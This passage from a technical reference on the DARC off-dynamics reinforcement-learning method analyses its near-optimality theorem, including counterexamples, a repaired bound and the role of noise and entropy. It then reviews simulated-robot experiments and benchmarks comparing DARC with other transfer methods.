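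For mismatch of this second kind, Tangri and Calliess use a better tool, a version of the simulation lemma for a single fixed policy. It averages the one-step total variation over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. For an episode with non-negative rewards, it becomes

|J_S(π) − J_T(π)| ≤ R_max · E_S [Σ TV(p_S, p_T)],

where the sum runs over the steps of the episode. Applying this to both policies in the shortcut example brings the permitted loss down to 0.21. In practice, nobody can compute it for π*, because nobody knows π*, and membership in the no-exploit set limits only its KL divergence. For many small errors, the ranking reverses. With the Gaussian shift of 1.6% over 1,000 steps, the expected sum of total variations is 6.3, far above Pinsker's 0.25. Both bounds are valid, so one can always take the smaller.

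### The guarantee concerns reward plus randomness

The theorem compares entropy-regularised returns, so its π* is the policy with the highest J_T, which may not have the highest average reward. With λ = 4, the shortcut policy's loss in J_T is only 0.006, but its average real reward is 0.087 below the 6 earned by always taking the long way. The loss in J_T is smaller because J_T includes an entropy bonus of 0.088 for the policy's randomness.

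With a finite number of actions |A|, the entropy bonus over H steps lies between 0 and H ln|A|. A policy within η of the best J_T is therefore within η + H ln|A| of the best expected total reward. For two actions and 1,000 steps, the second term is 693. If each step earned at most 1, the total reward could not exceed 1,000, so the term would be most of the maximum. Multiplying every reward by 100 would make the term negligible by comparison, but with λ still at 1, this scaling would also raise ε.

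With continuous actions, the gap between the two measures has no upper limit. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives a small example in which each action is a number between −1 and 1. A negative first action leads to a good state, and any other leads to a bad one. In the good state, a second action between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, and any other earns −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The policy with the highest reward goes to the good state and then chooses an action between −0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 1.

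The entropy bonus reverses this preference. In the good state, the policy must keep its actions within an interval of length 0.2, so its entropy is ln 0.2 = −1.61 and the state's value is 1 − 1.61 = −0.61. In the bad state, it can spread its actions over the full interval of length 2, so the state's value is −1 + ln 2 = −0.31. These figures leave out the example's small discount. The policy that maximises reward plus entropy goes to the bad state 57% of the time, and its average reward is about −0.15. Zhang and colleagues prove that adding similar traps to any task with continuous actions can push the entropy-regularised optimum towards any chosen behaviour without changing the policy that gets the most reward.

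They report the same kind of failure in practice. Soft actor-critic, the algorithm DARC uses, learned to steer a simulated quadrotor along a path under simplified dynamics but always failed under realistic ones, while PPO, a common algorithm that does not maximise entropy, succeeded. Tasks that need precise actions at critical moments, as many robot tasks do, are the most prone to this failure. For such a task, a policy could satisfy the theorem with a tiny η and still be useless.

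Continuous actions can also make R_max infinite. In the proof, Eysenbach and colleagues write the return of a trajectory as the sum of r − log π(a | s). A Gaussian policy can produce actions arbitrarily far out in its tails, where π(a | s) approaches zero and −log π(a | s) grows without limit. With an infinite R_max, the theorem guarantees nothing, even if ε is tiny.

Replacing −log π(a | s) at each step with its average, the entropy of the action choice, leaves J_S and J_T unchanged and removes this problem for discrete actions. The value of 10.69 for the shortcut assumes this replacement. With continuous actions, the problem remains because keeping actions within fixed limits bounds the entropy from above but not from below. A one-dimensional Gaussian, for example, has an entropy of −3.2 when its standard deviation is 0.01 and −5.5 when it is 0.001, and the entropy falls without limit as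 the standard deviation approaches zero. The range is therefore finite only if both π* and the trained policy keep a minimum amount of randomness in every state. Without such a condition, the constant in the theorem has no definite size in the robot tasks that DARC was designed for.

### The exact optimum and the trained policy

The theorem is about the policy that exactly maximises the corrected objective with an exact correction. A training run produces some other policy π̂, with its own mismatch cost D(π̂). If its corrected objective falls short of the maximum by κ, only the second step of the proof changes, and it loses at most κ. With the sharper constant, the result is

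J_T(π̂) ≥ J_T(π*) − 2R_max √(D(π̂)/2) − κ,

provided that D(π*) is at most D(π̂). A slightly imperfect optimiser therefore does little harm. The difficulty is that nobody can measure κ, because measuring it would require knowing the maximum that training failed to reach. A run that has settled on a mediocre gait can look exactly like one that has converged. Errors in the classifiers add to κ and also make the estimate of D(π̂) unreliable.

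The first step of the proof needs no optimum, and it gives the engineer something more practical. For any policy at all, trained well or badly,

J_T(π̂) ≥ J_S(π̂) − R_max √(D(π̂)/2).

For the shortcut policy at λ = 4, J_S is 6.14, so J_T must be at least 4.82. Using the averaged total variation instead of Pinsker's bound raises this lower bound to 5.99, and the true value is 6.00. The lower bound depends only on the policy being evaluated, and the simulator can supply everything in it except the real dynamics. But it does not guarantee near-optimality, because it does not limit how well the best policy, π*, could do in the real domain. Bounding that requires the simulator's estimate of π*'s performance, which is reliable only if π* has a low mismatch cost too.

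## Which conditions does the theorem need?

The proof of near-optimality needs the target optimum π* to lie in the no-exploit set, but Eysenbach and colleagues state a different assumption. Their Assumption 1 requires the expected reward of π* in the source to be within 2R_max√(ε/2) of its expected reward in the target. This assumption, which they call lightweight, requires the best real policy to remain good in the simulator but allows the simulator's best policy to do badly in reality. If several policies tie for best in the target, only one has to satisfy it.

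The proof begins by claiming that Assumption 1 guarantees membership in the no-exploit set. Lemma B.2 shows only the converse, that every policy in the set has similar returns in the two domains. A policy outside the set can also have similar returns, for example if the simulator is wrong about something the reward ignores or if its errors cancel over an episode.

Nobody can check either condition before training, because ε depends on the trained policy. When ε is at least half a nat and returns lie between 0 and R_max, every policy satisfies Assumption 1, since no two returns can differ by more than R_max. Membership can still fail at these values of ε.

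### A harmless mismatch that DARC avoids

This counterexample is original to this reference. An agent makes one choice. Action B gives a reward of 1 in both domains. Action A leads to state X or state Y, and both give a reward of 10. In the simulator, A leads to X with probability 1 − e^(−20) and to Y with probability e^(−20), about two in a billion. In reality, the two probabilities are swapped.

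The simulator is almost always wrong about where A leads, but this doesn't affect the reward. Every policy has the same return in both domains, so Assumption 1 holds with no gap. Every outcome is possible in both domains, so the coverage condition holds too. Training in the simulator without correction would find the target optimum, which chooses A in 99.99% of episodes.

DARC finds nearly the opposite policy. The KL divergence for A is (1 − 2e^(−20)) · ln[(1 − e^(−20))/e^(−20)], or about 20 nats, so the corrected value of A is 10 − 20 = −10. The corrected value of B is still 1. The best policy for the corrected reward therefore chooses A with probability 1/(1 + e^11), about 0.00002. Its J_T is 1.00, a loss of 9 from the target optimum of 10.00.

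The trained policy's mismatch cost is only 20 × 0.0000167 ≈ 0.00033 nats. But it chooses A so rarely that the −log π(a | s) term in the proof adds 11 to the return when it does, which makes R_max about 21. The theorem would then bound the loss at 4 × 21 × √(0.00033/2) ≈ 1.1. (If the average entropy replaces −log π, as in the shortcut example, R_max is 10.69 and the bound is 0.55.) The actual loss is at least eight times larger.

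The theorem still fails with a larger ε. The no-exploit set contains the target optimum only if ε is at least about 20 nats. But the best policy in that larger set is the target optimum, not the policy that DARC finds.

Small errors can add up to the same penalty over a long episode, even without the extreme probabilities in this example. Suppose a robot can trot or stand still, and trotting heats a motor slightly differently in the simulator. If the predicted temperature is off by a fifth of a standard deviation at each of 1,000 steps, the total penalty for trotting is 1,000 × 0.2²/2 = 20 nats, even if the temperature has no effect on the task. *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (2023) describes a similar failure in a grid world, where DARC stays stuck in a room because it avoids mismatched transitions that make little difference to the value.

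### A bound that does not require membership

A small change to the proof gives a bound that holds whether or not π* is in the no-exploit set. As before, the loss splits into three differences:

J_T(π*) − J_T(π_DARC) = [J_T(π*) − J_S(π*)] + [J_S(π*) − J_S(π_DARC)] + [J_S(π_DARC) − J_T(π_DARC)].

Two of these compare the same policy across the two domains. The argument for Lemma B.2 works for any policy π if we replace ε with that policy's mismatch D(π). The difference is therefore at most 2R_max√(D(π*)/2) for π* and at most 2R_max√(D(π_DARC)/2) for π_DARC.

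The remaining difference compares the two policies in the simulator. The trained policy maximises J_S(π) − λD(π), so

J_S(π_DARC) − λD(π_DARC) ≥ J_S(π*) − λD(π*),

and rearranging gives J_S(π*) − J_S(π_DARC) ≤ λ(D(π*) − D(π_DARC)). Adding the three bounds gives

J_T(π*) − J_T(π_DARC) ≤ 2R_max√(D(π*)/2) + 2R_max√(D(π_DARC)/2) + λ(D(π*) − D(π_DARC)).

When π* is in the no-exploit set, its mismatch cost is no larger than that of π_DARC, so the λ term is zero or negative and the bound is at least as strong as the published one. When π* is outside the set, the permitted loss grows by λ for each nat by which the mismatch cost of π* exceeds that of π_DARC.

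Assumption 1 can replace the bound on J_T(π*) − J_S(π*) because it limits that difference. It does not limit how much the penalty reduces the trained policy's simulated return. In the counterexample, this reduction is the entire loss, and the bound allows it to be as large as 20.

The repaired bound is also better in the original shortcut example. The table computes both bounds with the sharper constant, R_max in place of each 2R_max, and with R_max = 10.69.

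| λ | D(π_DARC) in nats | Loss allowed by the theorem | Loss allowed by the repaired bound | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36 | 17.7 | 8.30 | 3.35 |
| 4 | 0.031 | 2.65 | 2.07 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 0.00003 | does not apply | 0.95 | 0.007 |

At λ = 8, π* is outside the no-exploit set, so the theorem gives no guarantee, but the repaired bound gives the best of its three guarantees. Being outside the set is harmless here because π* incurs a penalty of only 0.012 nats.

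The repaired bound also gives a guarantee that can be stated before training. For any value of D(π_DARC), the quantity R_max√(D(π_DARC)/2) − λD(π_DARC) is at most R_max²/(8λ). With the sharper constant, the loss is therefore at most

R_max√(D(π*)/2) + λD(π*) + R_max²/(8λ).

The bound no longer includes the trained policy's mismatch. If π* has no mismatch, the bound shrinks towards zero as λ grows. Otherwise the best choice is λ = R_max/√(8D(π*)), which bounds the loss at 2R_max√(D(π*)/2). An engineer who has only an upper limit on D(π*) can use that limit instead, but the limit is hard to justify because π* is unknown.

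The proof requires π_DARC to be optimal for the corrected reward, but it doesn't require π* to be optimal in the target. Any other policy can therefore replace π* in the bound, including a controller that already works on the real robot. Running that controller in the simulator gives its simulator return J_S and, through the classifiers, an estimate of its mismatch cost. The bound then limits how much worse π_DARC can be than the existing controller.

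### How later papers treat the assumption

Guo and colleagues read Assumption 1 as requiring π* to be in the no-exploit set. They call this stringent and say that it may fail when the dynamics differ greatly. They seem right about that requirement, but "lightweight" is a fairer description if the assumption requires only similar returns. They also say that when π* is outside the set, it is not a good policy in the simulator. That doesn't follow, since in the counterexample π* is far outside the set and is also the best policy in the simulator.

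Their Lemma A.1 bounds DARC's loss without membership. It splits the loss into the same three differences and treats each policy's change between the domains much as the repaired bound does. For the comparison in the simulator, they start from the fact that π_DARC maximises the corrected reward, which gives

J_S(π*) − J_S(π_DARC) ≤ E_DARC[ΣΔr] − E_π*[ΣΔr],

where both averages are over simulated episodes. The right side equals D(π*) − D(π_DARC). In their step A.4, however, the two averages appear in the opposite order, which looks like a sign error. In the counterexample, the step as printed would say that 9 is at most −20.

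The reversed sign might not matter to the final result, because the proof's next step replaces the difference with a quantity that is the same in either order. This quantity is the total variation between the two policies' action choices, multiplied by the largest Δr and summed over the time steps. But the largest Δr can be tiny even when some corrections are hugely negative, so the quantity can be too small to bound the difference. Suppose A leads to a glitch state in 1% of simulated attempts and never in reality, and that every outcome of A still gives a reward of 10. The largest Δr is then ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01. DARC never chooses A, because the glitch makes A's mismatch penalty infinite. It therefore loses 9 in simulated return, while the step as printed allows a loss of only about 0.01.

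The sum also leaves out the later effects of a single choice. Two policies may differ only in their first action, which takes one of them into a region where the simulator is wrong at every step. Both would act identically in that region, so the later steps add nothing to the sum, even though only one policy goes there. Using D(π*) − D(π_DARC) avoids both problems because the mismatch cost already depends on where each policy goes.

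Xia and colleagues take Assumption 1 as a statement about returns. Their version uses discounted reward without an entropy term and replaces √(ε/2) with √(1 − e^(B−ε)), where B is the entropy of the source's next states minus that of the target's. This has the form of the Bretagnolle–Huber bound, with ε − B as the divergence. Their theorem is about a policy trained on filtered source data rather than on a corrected reward, and it has a separate term for how far that policy departs from one trained on the target data.

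Daoudi, Prieur and colleagues (2023), in *A Conservative Approach for Few-Shot Transfer in Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, avoid assumptions about π* by proving less. They show that for any policy π,

J_T(π) ≥ J_S(π) − [2R_max/(1 − γ)] · TV(ν_S, ν_T).

Here J is the discounted reward, R_max is the largest reward for one step, and ν_S and ν_T are the distributions of transitions that the policy π produces in the two domains. The result limits how far a policy's return can fall on transfer, but it doesn't compare the policy with the best one in the target domain.

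Two descriptions of the tasks that suit DARC fit the membership condition. Daoudi and colleagues find that DARC seems to work mainly when the source models the target accurately in some regions but not in others. Eysenbach and colleagues had the most success with tasks that the agent could complete in many ways in the source, only some of which were compatible with the target. In such tasks, a good policy for the real domain might stay where the two domains agree.

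### Which outcomes must be possible in which domain

Eysenbach and colleagues also assume that every transition possible in the real domain is possible in the simulator (the coverage condition). Without this condition, they argue, the best policy in the real domain might depend on behaviour that can't occur in the simulator, and it is unclear how an agent could learn that behaviour by practising there. They call the condition very weak in a workshop version of the paper, whose main text contains neither Assumption 1 nor the near-optimality theorem.

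The proof does not use the coverage condition. The mismatch cost already accounts for outcomes that occur only in reality. If the real foot trips on 5% of strides and the simulated foot never does, each stride adds −ln 0.95 ≈ 0.05 nats to the mismatch cost. This amount increases with the probability of the missing outcome.

This accounting doesn't help the agent discover what the simulator is missing. Suppose a real latch opens in 90% of attempts but never opens in the simulator. Each attempt incurs a penalty of −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.3 nats and earns nothing in the simulator, so training gives the agent no reason to try. If the best real policy depends on opening the latch, its mismatch, D(π*), will be at least 2.3 nats, and none of these bounds will give a useful guarantee. A small D(π*) therefore rules out the harmful violations of coverage, while rare outcomes that occur only in the real domain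 do little damage. Eysenbach and colleagues report success on one task that violates the condition, in which only the target domain has a wall behind the cheetah for it to bounce off.

Coverage matters for reweighting simulated episodes to match real ones, because reweighting cannot produce episodes that never occur in the simulator.

A finite mismatch cost requires the converse of coverage. Every transition that the policy makes in the simulator must be possible in reality, because otherwise log(p_S/p_T) is infinite for a transition that occurs. The theorem needs this to hold along the paths that both π* and the trained policy take in the simulator. Eysenbach and colleagues write that the converse need not hold, which is correct for the domains as a whole, since a policy can avoid the simulator's impossible transitions. Daoudi and colleagues state the general requirement when they note that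 replacing total variation with KL divergence in their bound needs *absolute continuity*, which here means that the source assigns zero probability wherever the target does.

The 1% glitch shows how severe this requirement is. The total variation for action A is only 0.01, so A's average return can't differ between the domains by more than 1% of the range of returns. Yet the KL divergence is infinite, and would be even if the glitch happened once in a billion attempts. An engineer could cap the correction to avoid an infinite penalty, but the trained policy would no longer maximise the theorem's objective.

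### Deterministic dynamics and added noise

Many simulators are deterministic. If the real domain is deterministic too, every transition has a mismatch penalty of zero or infinity, and a policy's total penalty is zero only if the two domains agree on every transition it takes.

This gives a strong guarantee when the simulator is exactly right in most places and wrong in a few. Any policy with zero mismatch cost produces the same episodes in both domains, so its return is the same in both. If such a policy exists, DARC finds the best one and loses no return in transfer.

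Most physical simulators have small errors everywhere. If friction is slightly wrong, the predicted position of a joint will be at least slightly wrong after almost every command. Every policy then has an infinite penalty, so the no-exploit set is empty for every finite budget.

Eysenbach and colleagues call this need for randomness the main limitation of their method. They write that the source dynamics must be "sufficiently stochastic" and suggest adding noise to the simulator or combining several simulators. Either change helps with coverage, because a wider spread of simulated outcomes is more likely to include the real one. But for the mismatch penalty to be finite, the real domain has to be noisy as well. If the real joint always moves to exactly 0.501 radians, a noisy simulator will produce many positions that are impossible in reality.

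Suppose the real joint has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_T, the simulated joint has noise σ_S, and their means differ by d. The KL divergence at each step is

ln(σ_T/σ_S) + (σ_S² + d²)/(2σ_T²) − ½.

Let d and σ_T both be 0.001 radians. Without simulated noise, the divergence is infinite. It is 2.3 nats per step with σ_S = 0.0001, 0.5 with σ_S = 0.001, and 47.7 with σ_S = 0.01. The divergence is smallest when the simulated noise matches the real noise, and more noise than that makes the simulator less realistic. Even at the minimum, the divergence from one step is as large as the theorem with the sharper constant allows for a whole episode, which is half a nat.

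Adding the same noise to both domains would lower the penalty further but make the robot less precise. To keep the penalty for a 1,000-step episode to at most half a nat, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.032 radians. This noise would jolt the real joint by a typical 1.8 degrees at every command to hide a simulator error of 0.06 degrees.

The noise that DARC adds to its classifiers' inputs changes only the estimated mismatch cost, not the robot's motion. The estimate may then be very small even when the mismatch cost in the theorem is infinite.

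### Two definitions of the target optimum

Eysenbach and colleagues define π* in Assumption 1 as the policy with the highest expected reward in the target domain, but in the theorem as the policy with the highest expected reward plus entropy. They require this second policy to satisfy Assumption 1, but the assumption limits only how much the policy's reward changes between the domains. The proof also needs to limit the change in its entropy bonus, which can differ if the policy visits different states in each domain and acts more randomly in some states than in others.

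Whether the theorem applies to the paper's grid world with the obstacle depends on how the optimal policy is defined. The policy with the highest reward walks around the obstacle and has no mismatch cost. The policy with the highest entropy-regularised return gives every action some probability, including walking into the obstacle. When the agent does this in reality, it stays where it is, but in the simulator it moves through. The mismatch cost of this policy is therefore infinite, which excludes it from every no-exploit set with a finite budget.

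The repaired bound handles this case because it allows a different comparison policy. This policy is the entropy-regularised optimum with every action on which the domains disagree removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. If the removed actions had total probability p in some state, the change lowers the entropy-regularised return by −ln(1 − p) for each visit to that state. For example, if π* walks into the obstacle 1% of the time from a neighbouring square, removing that action lowers the return by about 0.01 per visit. The altered policy never takes an action on which the domains disagree, and in this deterministic world DARC's policy doesn't either, so DARC's J_T is at least as high as the altered policy's. DARC is therefore near-optimal in the grid world, although the published theorem does not prove this.

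Removing actions causes little loss only when the optimal policy in the target domain rarely uses them. In the counterexample, that policy, π*, chooses the mismatched action A with probability 0.99988, so removing A causes a loss of −ln(0.00012) ≈ 9, which is all of DARC's loss.

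## What happened in experiments when the conditions held and when they failed?

DARC has done well in experiments where some good policy for the target domain behaves almost the same way in both domains, but it has often done badly where no such policy exists. In nearly all of these experiments, the target is an altered simulator that stands in for the real world.

### A joint that works only in the source

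In 2020, Eysenbach and colleagues tested DARC on three simulated robots. Each had one joint that worked in the source but received no torque in the target, whatever the policy commanded. The reacher is an arm with seven joints that has to bring its tip to a goal. The half cheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane, and the ant walks on four legs.

For each robot, the experimenters broke the joint whose failure caused the largest performance gap between a policy trained only in the source domain and one trained in the target domain. This left a lot of room for the reward correction to help, so breaking a random joint would probably show a smaller benefit.

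A fourth task added an obstacle instead of breaking a joint. On all four, they compared DARC with eight alternatives:

- training only in the source
- training only in the target
- training only in the target, with ten times as many updates per step
- training in the source, then fine-tuning in the target
- weighting source transitions by exp(Δr)
- PETS and MBPO, which learn a model of the dynamics
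- MATL.

On three of the four tasks, DARC matched or beat the final return of a policy trained directly in the target, with 5 to 10 times less target experience. Policies trained only in the source did much worse. DARC usually took ten source steps for every target step, so it moved most of the practice into the simulator rather than reducing the total.

Some simpler methods did as well as DARC on the easier tasks. Fine-tuning matched it on the reacher and the half cheetah, and extra updates in the target domain worked well on the reacher. PETS and MBPO also did well on those two robots but poorly on the ant, whose state is much larger. Each result is an average over only three training runs.

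These tasks suit DARC because the two domains agree whenever the policy commands zero torque at the broken joint. Commanding zero loses no reward in the target, where the joint doesn't respond to commands. In the reacher task it even increases the reward, because the reward subtracts a tenth of the squared size of the commands. So a policy can earn the highest possible reward in the target without incurring any mismatch penalty.

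The published theorem still doesn't strictly cover these tasks, for the same reason it doesn't cover the grid world with the obstacle. The policy it treats as optimal in the target domain will randomise its commands to the broken joint, and almost every such command counts as an infinite mismatch. The noise on the classifiers' inputs probably helps by making the estimated penalty for a small torque close to zero.

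The training record described earlier, in which the reacher's policy gradually stopped relying on the broken joint, fits this account. The return in the target domain did not start to rise until Eysenbach and colleagues turned on the reward correction.

Guo and colleagues later repeated this kind of test, with a joint that was intact in the source domain and broken in the target. DARC's returns in the two domains were very similar, and its policy had learned to keep its commands to the broken joint close to zero.

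### An obstacle and a fall

The fourth task in the 2020 tests rewards the half cheetah for speed in either direction. Running backwards is easier to learn, but the target, unlike the source, has a wall about 3 metres behind the start. DARC succeeded even though this difference breaks the coverage condition.

The violation is harmless because a cheetah that runs forwards never meets the wall. Its episodes are the same in both domains, so its mismatch penalty is zero. The missing transitions would matter only if the best policy needed the wall, for example to push off from it. Eysenbach and colleagues also added the cheetah's position along the track to its state. Without the position, the classifiers might not be able to distinguish a backward stride in open space from one into the wall.

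Another experiment used domains that differed in when an episode ended. A simulated humanoid practised in a source domain where every episode lasted 300 steps, even if it fell. In the target domain, a fall ended the episode. The task reward was always zero, so the policy could learn only from the reward correction and the entropy bonus. DARC learned to stay standing for nearly the whole episode, while policies trained on the zero reward in either domain fell immediately.

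Whether an episode ends is part of the dynamics, so continuing after a fall is a transition that can't happen in the target, and an exact correction would penalize it infinitely. A humanoid that never falls avoids this penalty. This explains the result better than the near-optimality theorem does, because the reward is zero everywhere and so every policy is optimal in the target, including one that falls immediately.

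Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that safe behaviour may emerge from DARC without anyone designing a reward for it. That seems right for the finished policy, but probably not for training. The classifiers learn from examples in the target domain that falls end episodes, so the robot presumably has to fall there several times first.

### The same fault in the simulator

In 2024, Guo and colleagues reversed the test by breaking a joint in the source and leaving it working in the target. The best policy for the target therefore uses a joint that is broken during training. For the half cheetah and reacher, the joint never works in the source. For the ant and the walker, a two-legged robot they added, it doesn't respond to commands 80% of the time. In a separate set of tests, no joint is broken, but gravity in the target is 1.5 times normal.

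| Difference between domains | Robot | DARC's return in source | DARC's return in target | Target optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint broken in source | Half cheetah | 6,995 | 4,133 | 8,543 |
| Joint broken in source | Ant | 5,197 | 4,280 | 6,183 |
| Joint broken in source | Walker | 3,896 | 2,669 | 3,899 |
| Joint broken in source | Reacher | −11.2 | −26.3 | −7.2 |
| Gravity × 1.5 in target | Half cheetah | 4,897 | 653 | 6,894 |
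| Gravity × 1.5 in target | Ant | 2,170 | 1,587 | 5,320 |
| Gravity × 1.5 in target | Walker | 4,130 | 257 | 4,254 |
| Gravity × 1.5 in target | Reacher | −17.2 | −55.3 | −8.3 |

DARC's return fell on transfer in all eight cases. With the broken joint, it reached 48% of the target optimum on the half cheetah and about 69% on the ant and the walker. With stronger gravity, it reached 9% on the half cheetah and 6% on the walker.

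The ant's average returns under stronger gravity are the same as those listed for a different change, half the normal density, so one pair may be a copying error. The "target optimum" must be the return of a trained policy rather than a true maximum, because in a test with 1.5 times normal density, DARC's return on the half cheetah in the target was 8,833, well above the listed optimum of 6,309.

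### How much of the loss comes from the failed condition?

Guo and colleagues attribute the broken-joint results to a failure of the assumption about the target optimum, which is correct but explains only part of the loss in performance. A policy that relies on the joint does badly in the source, where the joint doesn't work, and its mismatch penalty is large.

If DARC's trained half cheetah policy always sent zero to the dead joint, the cheetah's motion in the source would not change, because commands to that joint have no effect there. In the target, the joint would receive no torque, so the cheetah would move exactly as it did in the source. It would therefore earn about 6,995 in the target, or slightly more, since the reward penalizes smaller commands less.

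DARC's actual policy scored 4,133. Of its total shortfall of 4,410, at most about 1,550 comes from not using the joint. The other 2,860 or so, nearly two thirds, comes from sending commands to the joint that do nothing in the source but disturb the gait in the target. By the same calculation, such commands account for about 15 of the reacher's 19 lost points.

Guo and colleagues notice that DARC learns arbitrary commands for the dead joint, but they call this an artifact of the setting and consider the failed assumption the intrinsic reason for DARC's poor performance. By these figures, the arbitrary commands reduce performance more than the failed assumption does. An exact reward correction would have prevented DARC from learning them, because any torque at that joint leads to different next states in the two domains.

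The estimated correction was evidently not good enough. When the joint is broken in the source, random commands to it don't affect the motion there, and the policy earns an entropy bonus for them. Only the correction and the small penalty on large commands discourage them. When the joint is broken in the target, it still works in the source, so random commands disrupt the gait there and the ordinary reward also discourages them. This probably explains part of the difference between the two tests.

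Guo and colleagues raised the weight on the correction from 1 to 1.5 and 2. In most cases this brought the returns in the two domains closer together but lowered the return in the target. A larger weight should have helped if the only problem had been that the estimate was too small, so the classifiers may have been penalising useful actions as well.

More target data also made little difference. When the number of target steps rose from 20,000 to 50,000, the half cheetah's return in the target went from 4,133 to 4,037, the ant's from 4,280 to 4,342, and the walker's from 2,669 to 2,538.

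Another baseline used the same kind of classifiers to weight each source transition by the estimated p_T / p_S, limited to between 0.01 and 100, instead of changing the reward. With the broken joint, this earned 6,934 on the half cheetah, close to what DARC's policy would have earned with the joint's commands set to zero. It earned a higher return in the target than DARC in seven of the eight cases in the table, all except the ant with the broken joint. However, its returns fell sharply with other limits on the weights.

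### What happens as the joint fails more often

Guo and colleagues tested the ant with a joint that ignored commands in the source with probability 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. As the probability rose, DARC's return in the target fell, and the gap between its returns in the two domains widened. When the joint never worked, the ant and the walker earned close to nothing in the target. Because their returns in the source were also much lower than at 0.8, Guo and colleagues used 0.8 for these two robots in their main comparison.

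The decline is gradual, but the exact KL divergence is infinite at a failure probability of 0.2 as well as at 0.8, because an ignored command can't happen in the target. The total variation equals the failure probability, so it does rise gradually.

The coverage condition also fails abruptly when the failure probability reaches 1. At 0.8, a command still works in one attempt out of five, so the policy gets some practice with a working joint, but at 1 it gets none. Guo and colleagues also report a larger performance gap at 1, so the lack of coverage could be one reason the ant's performance collapses there, although the half cheetah did better under the same complete failure. They suggest the affected joint matters more to the ant's movement than to the half cheetah's.

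### When the whole simulator is slightly wrong

Gravity acts on the entire robot at every step, so the robot can't avoid the mismatch by running differently. The reward correction can therefore do little, as in the archery example. In a deterministic simulator, an error that occurs everywhere makes the mismatch penalty infinite, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Without that guarantee, a policy can perform very badly, as the returns under stronger gravity show.

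A policy can sometimes transfer well even when the conditions fail. When Guo and colleagues halved the density setting in the target, DARC's half cheetah earned 8,790 in the source and 8,328 in the target, a drop of only 5%. With stronger gravity, the same robot's return had dropped by 87%. Both changes affect the motion throughout the episode, so the exact mismatch cost is presumably infinite in both cases. That cost measures whether the next states differ, but a running gait can tolerate some differences much better than others. With the same density change, the walker's return fell from 2,449 to 773.

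A policy that earns a poor return in the source can still do much better in the target. With gravity halved in the target, the ant earned 348 in the source and 2,058 in the target.

### A benchmark for off-dynamics methods

Researchers usually test a new method on pairs of domains they designed themselves, which makes results hard to compare. *ODRL* (Lyu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a common benchmark with 80 walking and running tasks, 18 mazes for the ant and 24 tasks for a simulated robot hand. The source is the standard version of each environment. The target has different friction or gravity, joints with a restricted range, limbs of a different size, or a different maze.

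The main comparison covered 24 of these tasks. Each method had a million steps in the source domain and 100,000 in the target domain, and every run was repeated with five random seeds. No method did best on every task. PAR, which penalises transitions by comparing learned representations, did best on the walking and running tasks but failed on the maze and hand tasks.

On the hand tasks, only DARC and a method that weights transitions using the same kind of classifiers did comparatively well. The tasks were to spin a pen or open a door with a modified hand. Either the thumb and index finger could rotate only half as far as in the source, or four fingers had bones half as long.

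The restricted joints fit the conditions for DARC. The two domains have the same dynamics as long as the thumb and finger stay within the smaller range, so a policy that manages with less movement could have little mismatch. The shorter fingers fit the conditions less well because they change where the hand touches an object. In that case, the full-sized hand may just be easier to learn with. Lyu and colleagues used DARC to record data from the altered hands because soft actor-critic had learned nothing useful after 5 million steps in the target domain.

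No method earned a meaningful return in the mazes, although a maze with moved walls is similar in principle to the grid world and the cheetah's obstacle, both of which DARC handled. The mazes may have been too hard for reasons unrelated to the correction, since the ant earns a reward only when it reaches the goal, and ordinary training failed too. A new layout can also open passages that were closed in the source. If the best route uses one, training in the source can't include it.

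Plain soft actor-critic, trained on the pooled data from both domains with no adjustment, did well on many of the tasks. This is the most awkward result for reward correction, although soft actor-critic had more information than DARC because it learned from the target rewards, which DARC doesn't use. Where a robot can measure its own reward, training on pooled data is a fair and much simpler alternative.

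Weighting transitions often did worse than DARC in this benchmark, as in the 2020 tests, but usually did better in Guo and colleagues' tests. The ranking may have changed because the target is a restricted version of the source in the 2020 tests and many of the benchmark tasks, while the source is the restricted one in Guo and colleagues' broken-joint tests. However, the experiments also differ in their settings and in the amount of target data, and nobody seems to have isolated the cause.

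Lyu and colleagues also found no consistent relation between a policy's returns in the source and target domains. In an ant task where the target had half the normal friction, DARC learned a fairly good policy for the source but typically struggled in the target. VGDF, a method that keeps the source transitions whose estimated values best match the target, had the opposite result.

The size of the change also predicted performance poorly. When the target data was a fixed log, almost every method tested did well on an ant with severely restricted ankles. DARC wasn't part of that comparison, but the result is consistent with the idea that a large error does little harm if good policies can avoid it.

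### Changing rewards or discarding data

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues compared two versions of DADiff that use the same mismatch score differently. One subtracts the score from the reward. The other leaves the reward unchanged and trains only on a fixed percentage of each batch of source transitions, those with the lowest scores. They tested both on 16 tasks, combining four robots with four kinds of change, using a million source steps, 100,000 target steps and five random seeds.

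The reward-changing version beat DARC and PAR on most tasks. Chen and colleagues report an average improvement of 8.7% and a maximum of 42.3%, the latter on a half cheetah with an impaired back thigh, but they don't specify which baseline these percentages refer to. Methods that change the reward did poorly on three tasks: a half cheetah without thighs, a hopper with a large head and a hopper with altered friction. The data-selecting version performed almost as well on these tasks as VGDF, the strongest method, which takes more than three times as long to train.

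To find out why, Chen and colleagues compared the rewards in the source data after each treatment for the half cheetah without thighs and the hopper with the large head. Selection left more transitions with low rewards than reward modification did. They suggest that these transitions may teach the policy which states and actions to avoid. This explanation is tentative because they looked at two tasks and did not test whether adding or removing low-reward data changes the result.

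The way each method uses the score may also matter. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't affect selection, which depends only on how transitions rank within a batch, but reward modification subtracts that amount at every step. A large head or different friction affects much of the hopper's motion, so a sizeable part of the penalty may be unavoidable. Since the hopper's episode ends when it falls, a large penalty per step can make falling early yield a higher return than staying upright. This can't explain the failure on the half cheetah, whose episodes have a fixed length.

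Both versions need tuning. The first version often did worse without the penalty, but the best penalty weight depended on the task. On the half cheetah with the impaired thigh, weights of 0.5 and 5 worked equally well. In the second version, keeping all of the source data or none of it could hurt performance.

### When the target data is a set of demonstrations

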